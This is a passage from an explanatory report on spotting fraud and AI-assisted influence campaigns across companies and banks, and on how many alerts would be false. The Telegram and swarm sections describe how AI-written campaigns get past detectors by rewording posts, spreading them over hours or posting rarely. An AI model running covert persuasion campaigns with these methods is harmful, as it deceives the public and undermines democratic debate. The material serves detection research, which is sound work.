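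AI companies share leads much as banks share information about suspicious customers. One company recognizes a campaign, then passes on leads that others can look for in their own records. None of the companies has described pooling weak signals from several services before any of them had a suspect. The published evidence of benefit is also mostly qualitative. Anthropic says that partners' observations supported some of its conclusions about who was responsible, but the forum doesn't appear to have published how many campaigns its members found through sharing, or how many innocent customers the shared leads affected.

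Competition law is one reason for AI companies to be cautious about sharing information. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, notes that in 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, unless the information could reveal important business details or affect prices. An analyst would need to know the volume and purpose of customers' requests to spot a campaign that has been split up, and that information could fall under the exception.

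Another gap is that the forum's six members don't include the developer of Grok, which the security agencies list among the copied models. If the heating-oil crew wrote its letters with one company's model and cloned the driver's voice with another's, the two companies would probably have no reason to share information until one of them had recognized the fraud.

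## Can coordinated influence campaigns be detected when accounts no longer copy each other?

Influence campaigns produce almost no victim reports, so analysts pool data on what the accounts post and repost, and when. They look for what platforms call coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which accounts work together while posing as unconnected people. Existing methods can still detect AI-written campaigns that post often, but they miss most of those that post less and have trouble distinguishing covert operations from fan clubs.

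### Similarity networks

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the method on which many later detectors build. It assumes that independent people rarely behave alike in unusual ways. An analyst

1. chooses a trace that accounts might share, such as links, images, reposts or posting times, and drops accounts with too little activity to judge
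2. records which accounts left which traces, giving popular ones less weight
3. calculates how similar each pair of accounts is and keeps only the strongest ties
4. reads off the groups that those ties connect, and inspects them by hand.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 accounts, and 500 of them reposted the same viral video. Ann, Ben and Cara each reposted the video and two obscure posts. Ann and Ben have one obscure post in common, and Cara has none in common with either of them. Only five accounts reposted each obscure post.

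A common weight for a post is the logarithm of the number of accounts divided by the number that reposted it. The video gets ln(1,000/500) = 0.69, and each obscure post gets ln(1,000/5) = 5.30. The similarity of two accounts is the sum of the squared weights of the posts they share, divided by the total for one account, which here is the same for all three (0.69² + 2 × 5.30² = 56.6):

Ann and Ben: (0.69² + 5.30²) / 56.6 = 0.50

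Ann and Cara: 0.69² / 56.6 = 0.01

Without the weights, the two results would be 0.67 and 0.33, and everyone who liked the video would look slightly coordinated.

In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organization in Syria, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of ties and found one group amplifying messages for the organization and another amplifying messages against it. A percentage cutoff like this keeps some ties even when there is no campaign. If 200,000 pairs of accounts had shared a post, it would keep 1,000 ties. That is one reason for the inspection by hand, and for later methods that give each pair a p-value, like the scan of 26 influence operations.

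The researchers foresaw that operators would paraphrase their posts with language models, so in one test they ignored the wording and looked for accounts that had used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts active around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group on a single day was 404 accounts that had posted through an app that sent President Trump messages about gun deaths. Bot-detection software would have missed many of the accounts in these tests, because their behavior looked human.

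### Planting AI campaigns in Telegram

Rewriting removes copied text, as it does in phishing, but other traces may remain. The accounts may still post at the same time, reply to the same targets or make the same claim in different words, and the operator may reuse accounts from earlier campaigns.

To find out which traces of coordination remain, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, added AI-written campaigns to a dataset of real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They posted nothing on Telegram itself. They knew which channels were fake, which is almost never possible with real campaigns. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and each channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed a fictional claim, such as a rumor about an invented relief group.

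Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it catches | Campaign that weakens or defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes: 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42 to 0.54 |
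| Links | The same link: 1.00 | No link: no better than guessing |
| Similar wording | Reworded claims with distinctive names: 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague claims without names: 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day: 0.87 to 0.94 |

An operator can evade detectors that compare text, timing and links without giving anything up. The detector that compares meaning is much harder to evade. It turns each post into an embedding and counts how often two channels publish posts with similar embeddings within six hours of each other, adjusting for how much each channel posts. It worked just as well when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

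The detector is worse at finding quiet campaigns than its scores suggest. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the ten-channel campaign. To catch eight of the ten in the harder quiet campaign, it would also have flagged 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32 of 195. Channels that relay the same sources as one another were most likely to be wrongly flagged, so the mistakes fell unevenly across political groups. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and no Israeli ones. Staying quiet does limit the operator, though, who gets only a quarter as many posts out of each channel.

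The researchers also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model played 100 channels. Every detector failed on it, and the one based on meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The simulated channels wrote so much alike that ordinary ones scored about 40 times higher for similarity than real channels do, so simulations like this are a poor way to test detectors. The result also suggests that real campaigns may become harder to spot as more ordinary people write with AI.

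The detector had trouble telling the campaign's own channels from simulated channels it had persuaded. In each of two tests, 15 channels that followed the campaign began to repeat its claims in their own posts, and the detector flagged 11 of them, compared with about half of all ordinary channels.

AI accounts may also be detectable because their posts are too similar. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated ten AI agents that promoted a political candidate among 40 ordinary AI users. The campaign agents' posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary users, even when nobody had told the agents who their teammates were. The campaign agents also reposted the same material more often. But all ten shared a goal and a hashtag to promote, and a careful operator could vary the instructions.

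### Reused accounts and changed behavior

Rewording a post takes little effort, but a believable account takes time to build, so operators have a reason to reuse accounts. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, try to use this to detect manipulated product reviews. Their program first compares the star ratings in a block of reviews with the product's usual ratings, without considering who wrote them, and subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. It then adds each block's result to the score of every account that posted in it. An account that worked on many manipulated products therefore tends to score higher than a customer who happened to review one.

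One test used real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In each block of 30 reviews, the researchers changed six lower ratings to five stars and attributed them to invented accounts. This made the ratings look more unusual in only 64% of blocks, so a single block is weak evidence. The AUC was 0.50 (chance level) when each invented account appeared once and 0.80 when each appeared 16 times.

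However, counting each account's reviews worked better than the distortion score, with an AUC of 1.00 from four appearances onward, because few real customers review so often. The method's own contribution was visible only when the researchers compared each campaign account with an equally active innocent one, which made counting useless. The distortion score then reached an AUC of 0.74. In a search through about 1.7 million accounts, finding half of the planted ones required inspecting 907 accounts if ranked by number of reviews, or 5,144 if ranked by distortion.

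The score is therefore most useful for distinguishing suspicious accounts from merely busy ones. It can't detect accounts that an operator uses once and discards. Political opinion also has no measure as convenient as a star rating.

Operators also change what an account does, either to give it a new purpose or to avoid detection. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) represents an account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. Other symbols record whether a post contains text, a link or an image. The method splits the string into sessions wherever the account paused for over an hour, then measures how much each session differs from the one before. Rewording posts can't hide these changes, because the symbols don't record the words.

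Genuine users' behavior changed moderately from one session to the next, while bots' behavior often changed hardly at all or very abruptly. Accounts in the same influence campaign tended to change in similar ways. A method that compared these changes had an average F1 score of 0.88 across 32 campaigns on Twitter. Methods that compared posting times, hashtags or reposts scored 0.76, 0.56 and 0.53, respectively.

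The ranking changed for a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, some of which promoted cryptocurrency scams. Behavior change scored 0.94, while reposts and posting times each scored 0.99. The operator had varied the text, but the bots still reposted one another.

These scores come from favorable conditions. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, a far larger share than on a real platform. The program also learned from labelled accounts, so the test was closer to finding the remaining members of a known campaign than to discovering a new one.

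### The debate over AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in Science in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI-controlled personas that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) explains that their main worry is "synthetic consensus", a false impression that everyone agrees. People often adjust their opinions to those of their peers, so a hundred apparently independent voices could persuade people whom one advertisement wouldn't.

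It is uncertain whether swarms would change many minds. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign depended on people, who are slow and expensive. DiResta agrees in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

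Simulations can't establish how much influence campaigns change real people's beliefs. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that adding 80 opposing AI agents to a simulated debate raised the share of participants against capitalism by 33.2% and the share against abortion by 12.5%, but the other participants were also AI agents. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and state that their measure of changed beliefs doesn't estimate persuasion in the real world.

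Researchers also disagree about whether swarms would leave enough traces to be detected. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to vary their slang and schedules, and eventually to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. But Orlando and colleagues' agents became more alike without being told to. The Telegram tests partly support both sides, because the detector caught busy campaigns in any style but missed quiet ones.

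Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor live traffic for unusual coordination, with public audits. They don't expect perfect detection, but they want operators to need more resources to stay hidden. They also propose optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm of AI-controlled accounts and let users hide them.

### Fans, activists and breaking news

The main objection to all these detectors is that innocent people coordinate too. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) found that the Twitter cluster with the most apparently coordinated accounts was promoting K-pop bands for music awards. K-pop fans also organize for political causes. In *Multilingualism, Transnationality, and K-pop in the Online #StopAsianHate Movement* (2025), they made up more than a quarter of the English-language users studied and more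 than half of those using other languages. News can make posts look coordinated without any organizer, because thousands of people press the same share button and post an identical headline.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones, or harmless groups from harmful ones. Coordination, authenticity and harm are separate questions. For example, activists can coordinate openly under their own names, and one person can run a single fake account alone.

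AI may make coordinated campaigns even harder to distinguish from honest activity. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can develop shared conventions spontaneously when they interact. If many honest people let such agents post for them, their accounts could start to look coordinated.

Analysts can reduce false alarms by looking for traces that innocent people have little reason to leave. Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had shared handles, including 23 that took the same handle within five days. Fans rarely need to share handles, but a careful AI campaign rarely needs to either. Analysts can also require several traces at once or set a higher threshold for linking two accounts, which reduces false alarms but misses more campaigns.

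Schroeder and colleagues instead argue that platforms should judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, not whether their claims are true. This is the most convincing answer because it points to evidence that public posts don't contain, such as the devices behind the accounts, and so offers a way past the benign-coordination barrier.

Loose standards of evidence can lead people to mistake political opponents for bots. After strikes on data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, viral claims involving supporters of Germany's AfD, the MAGA movement and Reform UK suggested that Russian bots had gone quiet. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

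### What platforms and researchers can see

A platform can see logins and devices only on its own service. An operator might write posts with one company's AI, publish them on a second company's site and promote them on a third. Companies mostly share leads after one of them has recognized an operation, as with model copying. Outside researchers can compare several platforms if they can get the data.

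Researchers have lost much of their access to social media data. X withdrew its free data service for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a report by a UK taskforce, which found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Telegram is an exception for public channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected more than a million messages through its official interface.

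The European Union, by contrast, requires platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of its population each month to give researchers access to data under its Digital Services Act. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services covered in August 2026, so the duty now applies to a leading AI service. In conference notes titled *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) calls the access helpful but imperfect.

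One problem is that the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, anonymized and predefined data sets. Researchers can't build a similarity network from totals, because to compare two accounts they need to know which posts each one reposted, even if codes replace the account names.

### What recent takedowns show

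In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shut down two operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to support fake journalists and a supposed think tank that spread anti-Ukraine propaganda. A think tank can publish under one name, and a fake journalist can place an article in a real outlet. Neither needs a crowd of similar accounts, so a similarity network would have little to compare.

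The Iranian operation included mass commenting, which is easier to detect in this way. But OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers both groups' internal reporting, which no analysis of public posts could have uncovered. The fact that staff reported on their work also suggests that people were in charge. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes human-led campaigns that use AI from swarms, whose agents act with some autonomy, and these two operations seem closer to human-led campaigns.

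OpenAI's earlier investigation, which began with one ChatGPT user's disclosures, didn't depend on accounts resembling one another either. An AI company would get neither kind of evidence if the operators ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

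## How many alarms would be false, and who bears them?

Fan clubs, homework deadlines and honest oil dealers can all produce activity that looks like a campaign. A scheme that searched a whole country's reports would find far more innocent groups than criminal ones, so even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms.

### A national scheme in numbers

Suppose an office pools reports from a country's banks, platforms and police. Every year its software examines a million clusters of reports, each linked by a shared payee account, phone number or other feature. Fifty of the clusters are real campaigns. The software catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

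The office then gets 30 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 3%. The detector clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent clusters, yet 97% of its alerts are wrong. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that an alert is right = (real clusters / innocent clusters) × (sensitivity / false alarm rate)

There are about 20,000 innocent clusters for every real one, and the detector is 600 times as likely to flag a real cluster as an innocent one. It therefore flags about 3 real clusters for every 100 innocent ones. For half of the flagged clusters to be real, the office would need a false alarm rate of about 0.003%, or 30 false alarms per million innocent clusters.

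| Change to the scheme | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 5 real campaigns instead of 50 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 500 real campaigns instead of 50 | 300 | 1,000 | 23% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.003% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.0003% | 30 | 3 | 91% |

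Better sensitivity hardly helps, because it can't go above 100%. Even a detector that caught every campaign would need a false alarm rate of 0.005% for half its alarms to be real. The false alarm rate can keep falling, and each tenfold cut multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by ten.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. It concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software, contrary to what people in the field had thought. A later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, added that the required rate may sometimes be unattainable.

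The base rate matters as much as the false alarm rate, but nobody knows how many campaigns a country has. With the same software, precision (the share of alerts that are real) would be 0.3% if there were 5 campaigns a year and 23% if there were 500. The office could raise precision by examining fewer clusters, for example only those in which at least one victim has complained. If that removed 90% of the innocent clusters and no real ones, it might cut the false alerts to 100. The gain would probably be smaller, because innocent clusters with a complaint seem more likely than others to fool the detector.

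If each false alert flags a cluster of ten accounts on average, the 1,000 false alerts would put about 10,000 innocent account holders under suspicion every year.

### Are 95% of bank alerts really false?

Banks already work with low precision. People in the industry often say that up to 95% of alerts from anti-money-laundering software are false. Among research papers, *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95% to 98%, *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says the share can exceed 98%, and *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) says it is over 90%. All three cite earlier publications for the number. In a guest post on a fraud-detection vendor's website, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, Furst (2017) attributes a figure of 90% to 95% to a report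 by the consulting firm PwC. The claim has therefore circulated for at least nine years, mostly without a count of anyone's alerts to support it.

Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 US banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from a single alert, about 96% of alerts led to no report. Banks often combine several alerts in one report, which would make the true share somewhat lower. EY (2018) also surveyed banks and found that the share of alerts that became reports had not improved since 2014.

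So the 95% claim is about right if a "false" alert is one that a bank closed without filing a report. It doesn't mean that 95% of the customers were innocent. An analyst reviewing one of the heating-oil crew's mule accounts might reasonably decide that its holder was selling furniture and close the alert. The bank would then count it as a false positive. The reports that banks do file are suspicions, and many concern people who did nothing wrong.

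It is harder to establish how often investigators use the reports. Among banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The institute represents large banks, which would like lighter reporting duties, and its figure leaves out investigators who find a report in the government's database and never contact the bank. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72% of staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators could have used some reports even if most reports went unused.

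FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) doesn't settle the question either. Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and officials searched the wider database more than 63.9 million times. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency traced 11.7% of its new cases to a filing, usually a suspicious activity report. The FBI counted about 20,000 of these reports on subjects in five of its programs, equal to 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies also use the reports, and a report may turn out to be useful years later, so 0.4% is not the share of all reports that prove useful, which nobody publishes.

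In the same review, about 90% of surveyed users call the data valuable. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that this measures satisfaction, not effectiveness, and FinCEN itself warns that too few users answered the survey. Banks also have a reason to file too many reports. Greg Baer told US senators on behalf of the industry that examiners judge large banks by things they can count, such as alerts and reports (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). A bank that files when in doubt therefore looks diligent, and a national office that measured itself by its number of alerts would have the same incentive.

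### Getting fewer false alerts

The easiest improvement is to rank alerts and review the most suspicious first. The 2021 paper on alert optimization describes a model trained to score the alerts that a bank's existing rules had produced. On real banking data, the model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept more than 90% of the correct ones. Norway's DNB bank tested a model that cut manual reviews by 51% and caught 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of such technology.

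If the national office matched the 2021 paper's results, it would have about 200 false alerts and 27 correct ones. Precision would rise from 3% to 12%. An office with time for 100 investigations a year would find about 12 campaigns, compared with three if it picked from the original list at random.

Twelve percent is still far below even odds, and a model trained on analysts' past decisions will tend to miss whatever they missed. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* tested a safeguard against this by having a separate team evaluate the lowest-scoring alerts, which its software closed automatically. An office could do the same with a random sample of the clusters it ignores, which would also help it estimate roughly how many campaigns it misses.

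Another method lets the office choose the share of wrong names it will tolerate. The standard procedure, from the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, controls the false discovery rate. The office

1. calculates a p-value for every cluster and sorts them from smallest to largest
2. compares the cluster in position k with the cutoff k × q / m, where q is the tolerated share and m is the number of clusters
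3. finds the last cluster on the list that is below its cutoff, and flags it and everything above it.

With a million clusters and a tolerated false-alarm share of 10%, the top cluster needs a p-value below one in 10 million, and the 30th needs one below three in a million. Suppose 30 campaigns have p-values that small. About three innocent clusters will too, so about 9% of the 33 clusters on the list are false alarms. The cutoff tightens automatically if fewer campaigns stand out, which is useful when nobody knows the base rate.

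It is hard to get p-values that are accurate at three in a million. A scan that compares the real data with 999 random data sets can't produce a p-value below one in a thousand. The office would need over 300,000 random data sets, and these would have to reproduce extremely rare coincidences at realistic rates. The 10% is also an average over the whole list, so the clusters near the bottom are much more likely to be wrong than those at the top. It applies to clusters rather than people, so a correctly flagged campaign can still include someone who only lent a cousin a phone.

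The office can avoid p-values by running its entire search on past weeks. It counts how many clusters would have passed each threshold over the last year and chooses the threshold that about 30 innocent clusters would have passed. A count of 30 typically varies by 5 or 6 by chance, so the estimate is good enough to act on. Neill's scans of medicine sales and Khilar's monitoring of AI accounts both suggest that past data works better than simulated data for this.

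The threshold has to be reset regularly, because people and their reporting habits change. The office might do this every quarter using the latest 52 weeks. If some of those weeks contain campaigns that nobody noticed, the threshold will be a little too high, and similar campaigns will continue to go undetected.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An alert that is probably wrong can still justify a mild response. Acting makes sense when the chance that the alert is right exceeds

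cost to an innocent person / (cost to an innocent person + loss prevented)

Suppose that holding a payment for a day costs an innocent customer $10 in inconvenience and saves one of the heating-oil victims $480. The hold is worth it if the chance of fraud is above 2%. Suppose also that freezing an account costs an innocent holder $2,000 in missed rent, bank fees and lost business, and that freezing a mule account saves the $4,800 that passes through it. Freezing is worth it only if the chance that the account is a mule is above 29%. With a precision of 3%, the office should hold payments and leave accounts open. The costs to innocent people are guesses, but the gap between 2% and 29% is large enough that some error in them would not close it.

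A bank can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from Axelsson's problem, in which hackers are so rare among users that responding to every alarm is too expensive. Ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies that set a waiting time before a response. The heating-oil crew's mules empty their accounts within a day or two, so the bank would have little time to wait unless it briefly held the money.

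India is about to try something similar nationwide. In August 2026 its Supreme Court gave the central bank four weeks to write a procedure for mule accounts, according to Roy's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*. The central bank published a draft in September and, on November 27, final rules that take effect in July 2027, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026).

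Under the draft, a bank would hold only the disputed sum and tell the customer immediately. The customer would have 20 days to explain the payment, and the bank 10 days to consider the answer. If the bank still had doubts, it would refer the case to the police, who would have 30 days to issue an order (Free Press Journal, *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?*, 2026). No hold could last more than 60 days without such an order or another authority's direction, and banks would block a whole account only as a last resort. The central bank changed the draft after consultation, so some of these details may differ in the final rules.

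This is much better than an indefinite freeze, but mistakes would still hurt innocent customers. Someone who answered on the first day could wait another ten days for the money. The draft also let monitoring software flag any payment of 1,000 rupees (roughly $10) or more, so the number of holds could be very large if banks set their software loosely. In *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, Gupta (2026) asks whether every small cooperative bank has the staff and governance to use this power fairly.

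India's central bank has also proposed letting customers block their own outgoing payments with a "stop switch" and have a trusted person approve transfers above a limit they set, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026). If a customer uses these unnecessarily, nobody else's account is affected.

The Reserve Bank of India plans a platform that would give the paying bank a risk score for the payee before the money leaves, which could stop a scam in time. But an honest dealer wrongly given a high score might lose customers without ever learning why.

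### Panics, duplicates and planted reports

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that the reports are honest and separate. Duplicate reports are the easiest problem to fix. If each report includes the payment's reference number, the office can count payments instead of reports, so a victim who reports the same payment to three agencies is counted once. For reports without a payment, such as complaints about an attempted scam, the office needs a looser match on the date, the phone number and the name the caller used.

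News stories are more troublesome. Suppose a television program warns about fake heating-oil bills, and 30 worried customers report the same honest dealer the next day. The reports all share the dealer's account, so grouping by account makes the mistake look more convincing. An analyst who compares the dealer only with its own history of few reports will think the fraud is obvious. It would be better to compare it with other dealers during the same week, since their customers watched the same program, and to ask each customer whether the oil arrived. The office can also keep a calendar of such stories and require stronger evidence for a week after each one.

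Somebody could also plant reports, either to smear a rival or to overload investigators. AI makes this easier because it can word every false complaint differently. Investigators can't throw out every complaint that an AI system wrote, because honest victims use chatbots too. None of the evaluations of banks or health agencies described earlier counts planted reports, so their frequency is unknown.

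Even the possibility of planted complaints limits what complaints can prove. Suppose one fuel dealer in 100,000 is a fraud, and one honest dealer in 10,000 has a rival willing to plant complaints. However many complaints arrive, they can be at most 10,000 times as likely for a fraudulent dealer as for an honest one. The odds that the dealer is a fraud therefore can't rise above 1 to 10, and the hundredth complaint barely changes them.

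Flooding works even if nobody believes the false reports. If 2,000 fake clusters joined the office's 1,030 alerts, precision would fall from 3% to 1%. An office that could investigate 200 alerts would then find two campaigns instead of six. A patient operator might add false reports slowly over a year, so that the office raised its threshold to keep the number of alarms constant.

Several safeguards would make this harder:

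- Count a complaint fully only if a bank confirms that the person paid the account in question. A rival would then have to send money to the business it wanted to harm, from accounts in real names. If only one honest dealer in ten million had a rival who would go that far, the odds could rise to 100 to 1.
- Cap the weight of any single source, so that a thousand complaints through one web form can't outweigh reports from eight banks.
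- Use unconfirmed complaints to decide what to investigate, never to freeze money automatically.
- Record where each report came from, so that the office can delete a planted batch and recalculate every score and threshold that used it.

A drawback of requiring a confirmed payment is that reports from victims who paid in cash or gift cards would count for less, as would reports from people who recognized a scam and refused to pay. The office could count these reports separately and still use them to track a scam it already knew about.

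### The people behind a false alert

In October, *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reported on Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. He says Bank of America suddenly closed his business account with about $50,000 in it, and that 18 months later he still can't get the money. He is suing. The case shows how long a freeze can last when no rule sets a deadline, though it is one customer's account of a dispute with one bank and doesn't show that pooled data was involved.

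Customers often can't find out why a bank closed their account. US banks may explain a closure but don't have to, and they can't reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants the explanation to be mandatory. Since April 28, 2026, UK providers have had to give most customers with new accounts 90 days' notice and a specific reason, according to *Account frozen or closed*, a guide from Banxta, a company that helps businesses find accounts. But providers that suspect serious crime are exempt, so the rule does little for customers whom a fraud detector has wrongly flagged.

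A shared list can spread one bank's mistake to all the others. When Singapore launched its COSMIC platform, the regulator said it wasn't advisable to tell people they were listed, because criminals could then cover their tracks. Devaraj and Wong (2024) reported in *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* that customers should respond promptly if a bank asks about their transactions. If the bank does ask, an innocent customer has a chance to clear things up.

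The regulator has a sound reason for secrecy, because the heating-oil crew would abandon its other 39 mule accounts if it learned that a bank had listed one. But secrecy also hides errors from the banks. Someone who doesn't know about a listing can't dispute it, and a bank that hears no complaint may count the alert as correct. If a second bank then closes the customer's account because of the listing, the first may take that as confirmation. Recording which bank made the original judgment would prevent this double counting. An expiry date on each listing would limit the damage from errors, and a bank that withdrew a listing would need to notify every bank that had read it.

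False alerts also won't be spread evenly across customers. Suppose a tenth of customers often receive money from many people for innocent reasons, such as a community savings club, and a detector wrongly flags them five times as often as everyone else. That tenth would bear 36% of all false alerts. Removing nationality from the data wouldn't solve this if payment patterns differ between communities. The office would need to measure false alerts separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to it.

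Banks can also single out groups for reasons unrelated to fraud. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported in June that more than 20,000 US consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts thought banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. A shared fraud list would give any bank that wanted to drop immigrant customers an excuse. False alarms also hurt low-income customers more, because a ten-day hold on $500 can mean missed rent for someone without savings.

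### The people a missed campaign harms

Undetected fraud also has innocent victims, and there may be more of them than false alarms have. In the national scheme, the detector misses 20 campaigns a year. If every campaign were the size of the heating-oil fraud, 8,000 people would lose a total of $3.8 million to the missed ones. If the office stopped each of the 30 campaigns it does catch at the halfway point, it would spare 6,000 people and save them $2.9 million.

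The false clusters contain 10,000 innocent account holders. If the office holds one payment for each of them for a day, at $10 per hold, the cost is $100,000, and the scheme is clearly worthwhile. If it freezes all their accounts, the cost is $20 million, about seven times the savings. It would therefore be a mistake for the office either to refuse to act on weak evidence at all or to treat every alert as proof.

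Raising the threshold would also harm people. If the office required even odds that a campaign was real before raising an alert, and this cut its sensitivity from 60% to 30%, it would catch 15 fewer campaigns. At the same savings per campaign, another 3,000 people would lose money, and most would never know that the office had held back an alert.

Some criminals are found only because someone followed up on unremarkable transactions. PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring?* (2019) retells an Australian case in which members of a syndicate sent several transfers of less than A$10,000 each to avoid a reporting rule, using different branches and false identity details. Variations in the addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth exposed them, and a key member went to prison for more than seven years.

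Quick freezes also return money. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid response program in fiscal year 2025. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million to victims during the year. These cases began with a known theft, so they are stronger evidence for acting fast after a confirmed report than for freezing accounts on a statistical alert.

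Even then, victims may have to wait for money that a bank has already frozen. On November 30, 2026, Hindustan Times' *Digital fraud* (2026) reported that India's Supreme Court had required banks to release frozen funds to fraud victims within 48 hours of a refund order.

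## Can reports be pooled without exposing the people in them?

Pooling can hurt innocent customers even before a bank acts on a false alert, because somebody outside their own bank may see their payments and complaints. Cryptography can prevent much of this exposure when banks only compare lists of suspicious accounts or add up complaints. It helps less when they search everyone's ordinary payments for a campaign nobody has noticed yet. Five Dutch banks set up a company for that kind of search in 2020 and decided to close it four years later, after concluding that a new EU law would not allow it.

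### What a pooled record reveals

A heating-oil victim's record would show that she lost $480 and perhaps how the crew fooled her. She might not want her family or employer to know. Criminals also buy lists of past victims, because someone who has paid once may pay again.

The pool would contain far more innocent people than victims. To include the crew's 400 payments, the eight sending banks would share all 500,000 payments from those three weeks, about 1,250 legitimate ones for each fraudulent one. Payments can also be very personal. When the Dutch banks planned to pool theirs, Raad van State (2022), which advises the Dutch government on draft laws, pointed out that the data would include medical bills, criminal fines, party and union memberships, and visits to casinos, sex clubs and cannabis cafés.

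A bank's suspicion is sensitive too, since other banks that see it may turn the customer away.

### Replacing account numbers with codes

The simplest protection is to replace each account or phone number with a hash, a code that a standard formula computes from the number. The same number always gives the same code, so two banks can see that their customers paid the same account without sharing its number. Nobody can run the formula backward, but anybody can hash every possible number and look for a matching code. US phone numbers have ten digits, so there are at most ten billion of them, and a computer that hashes a billion numbers a second can try them all in ten seconds.

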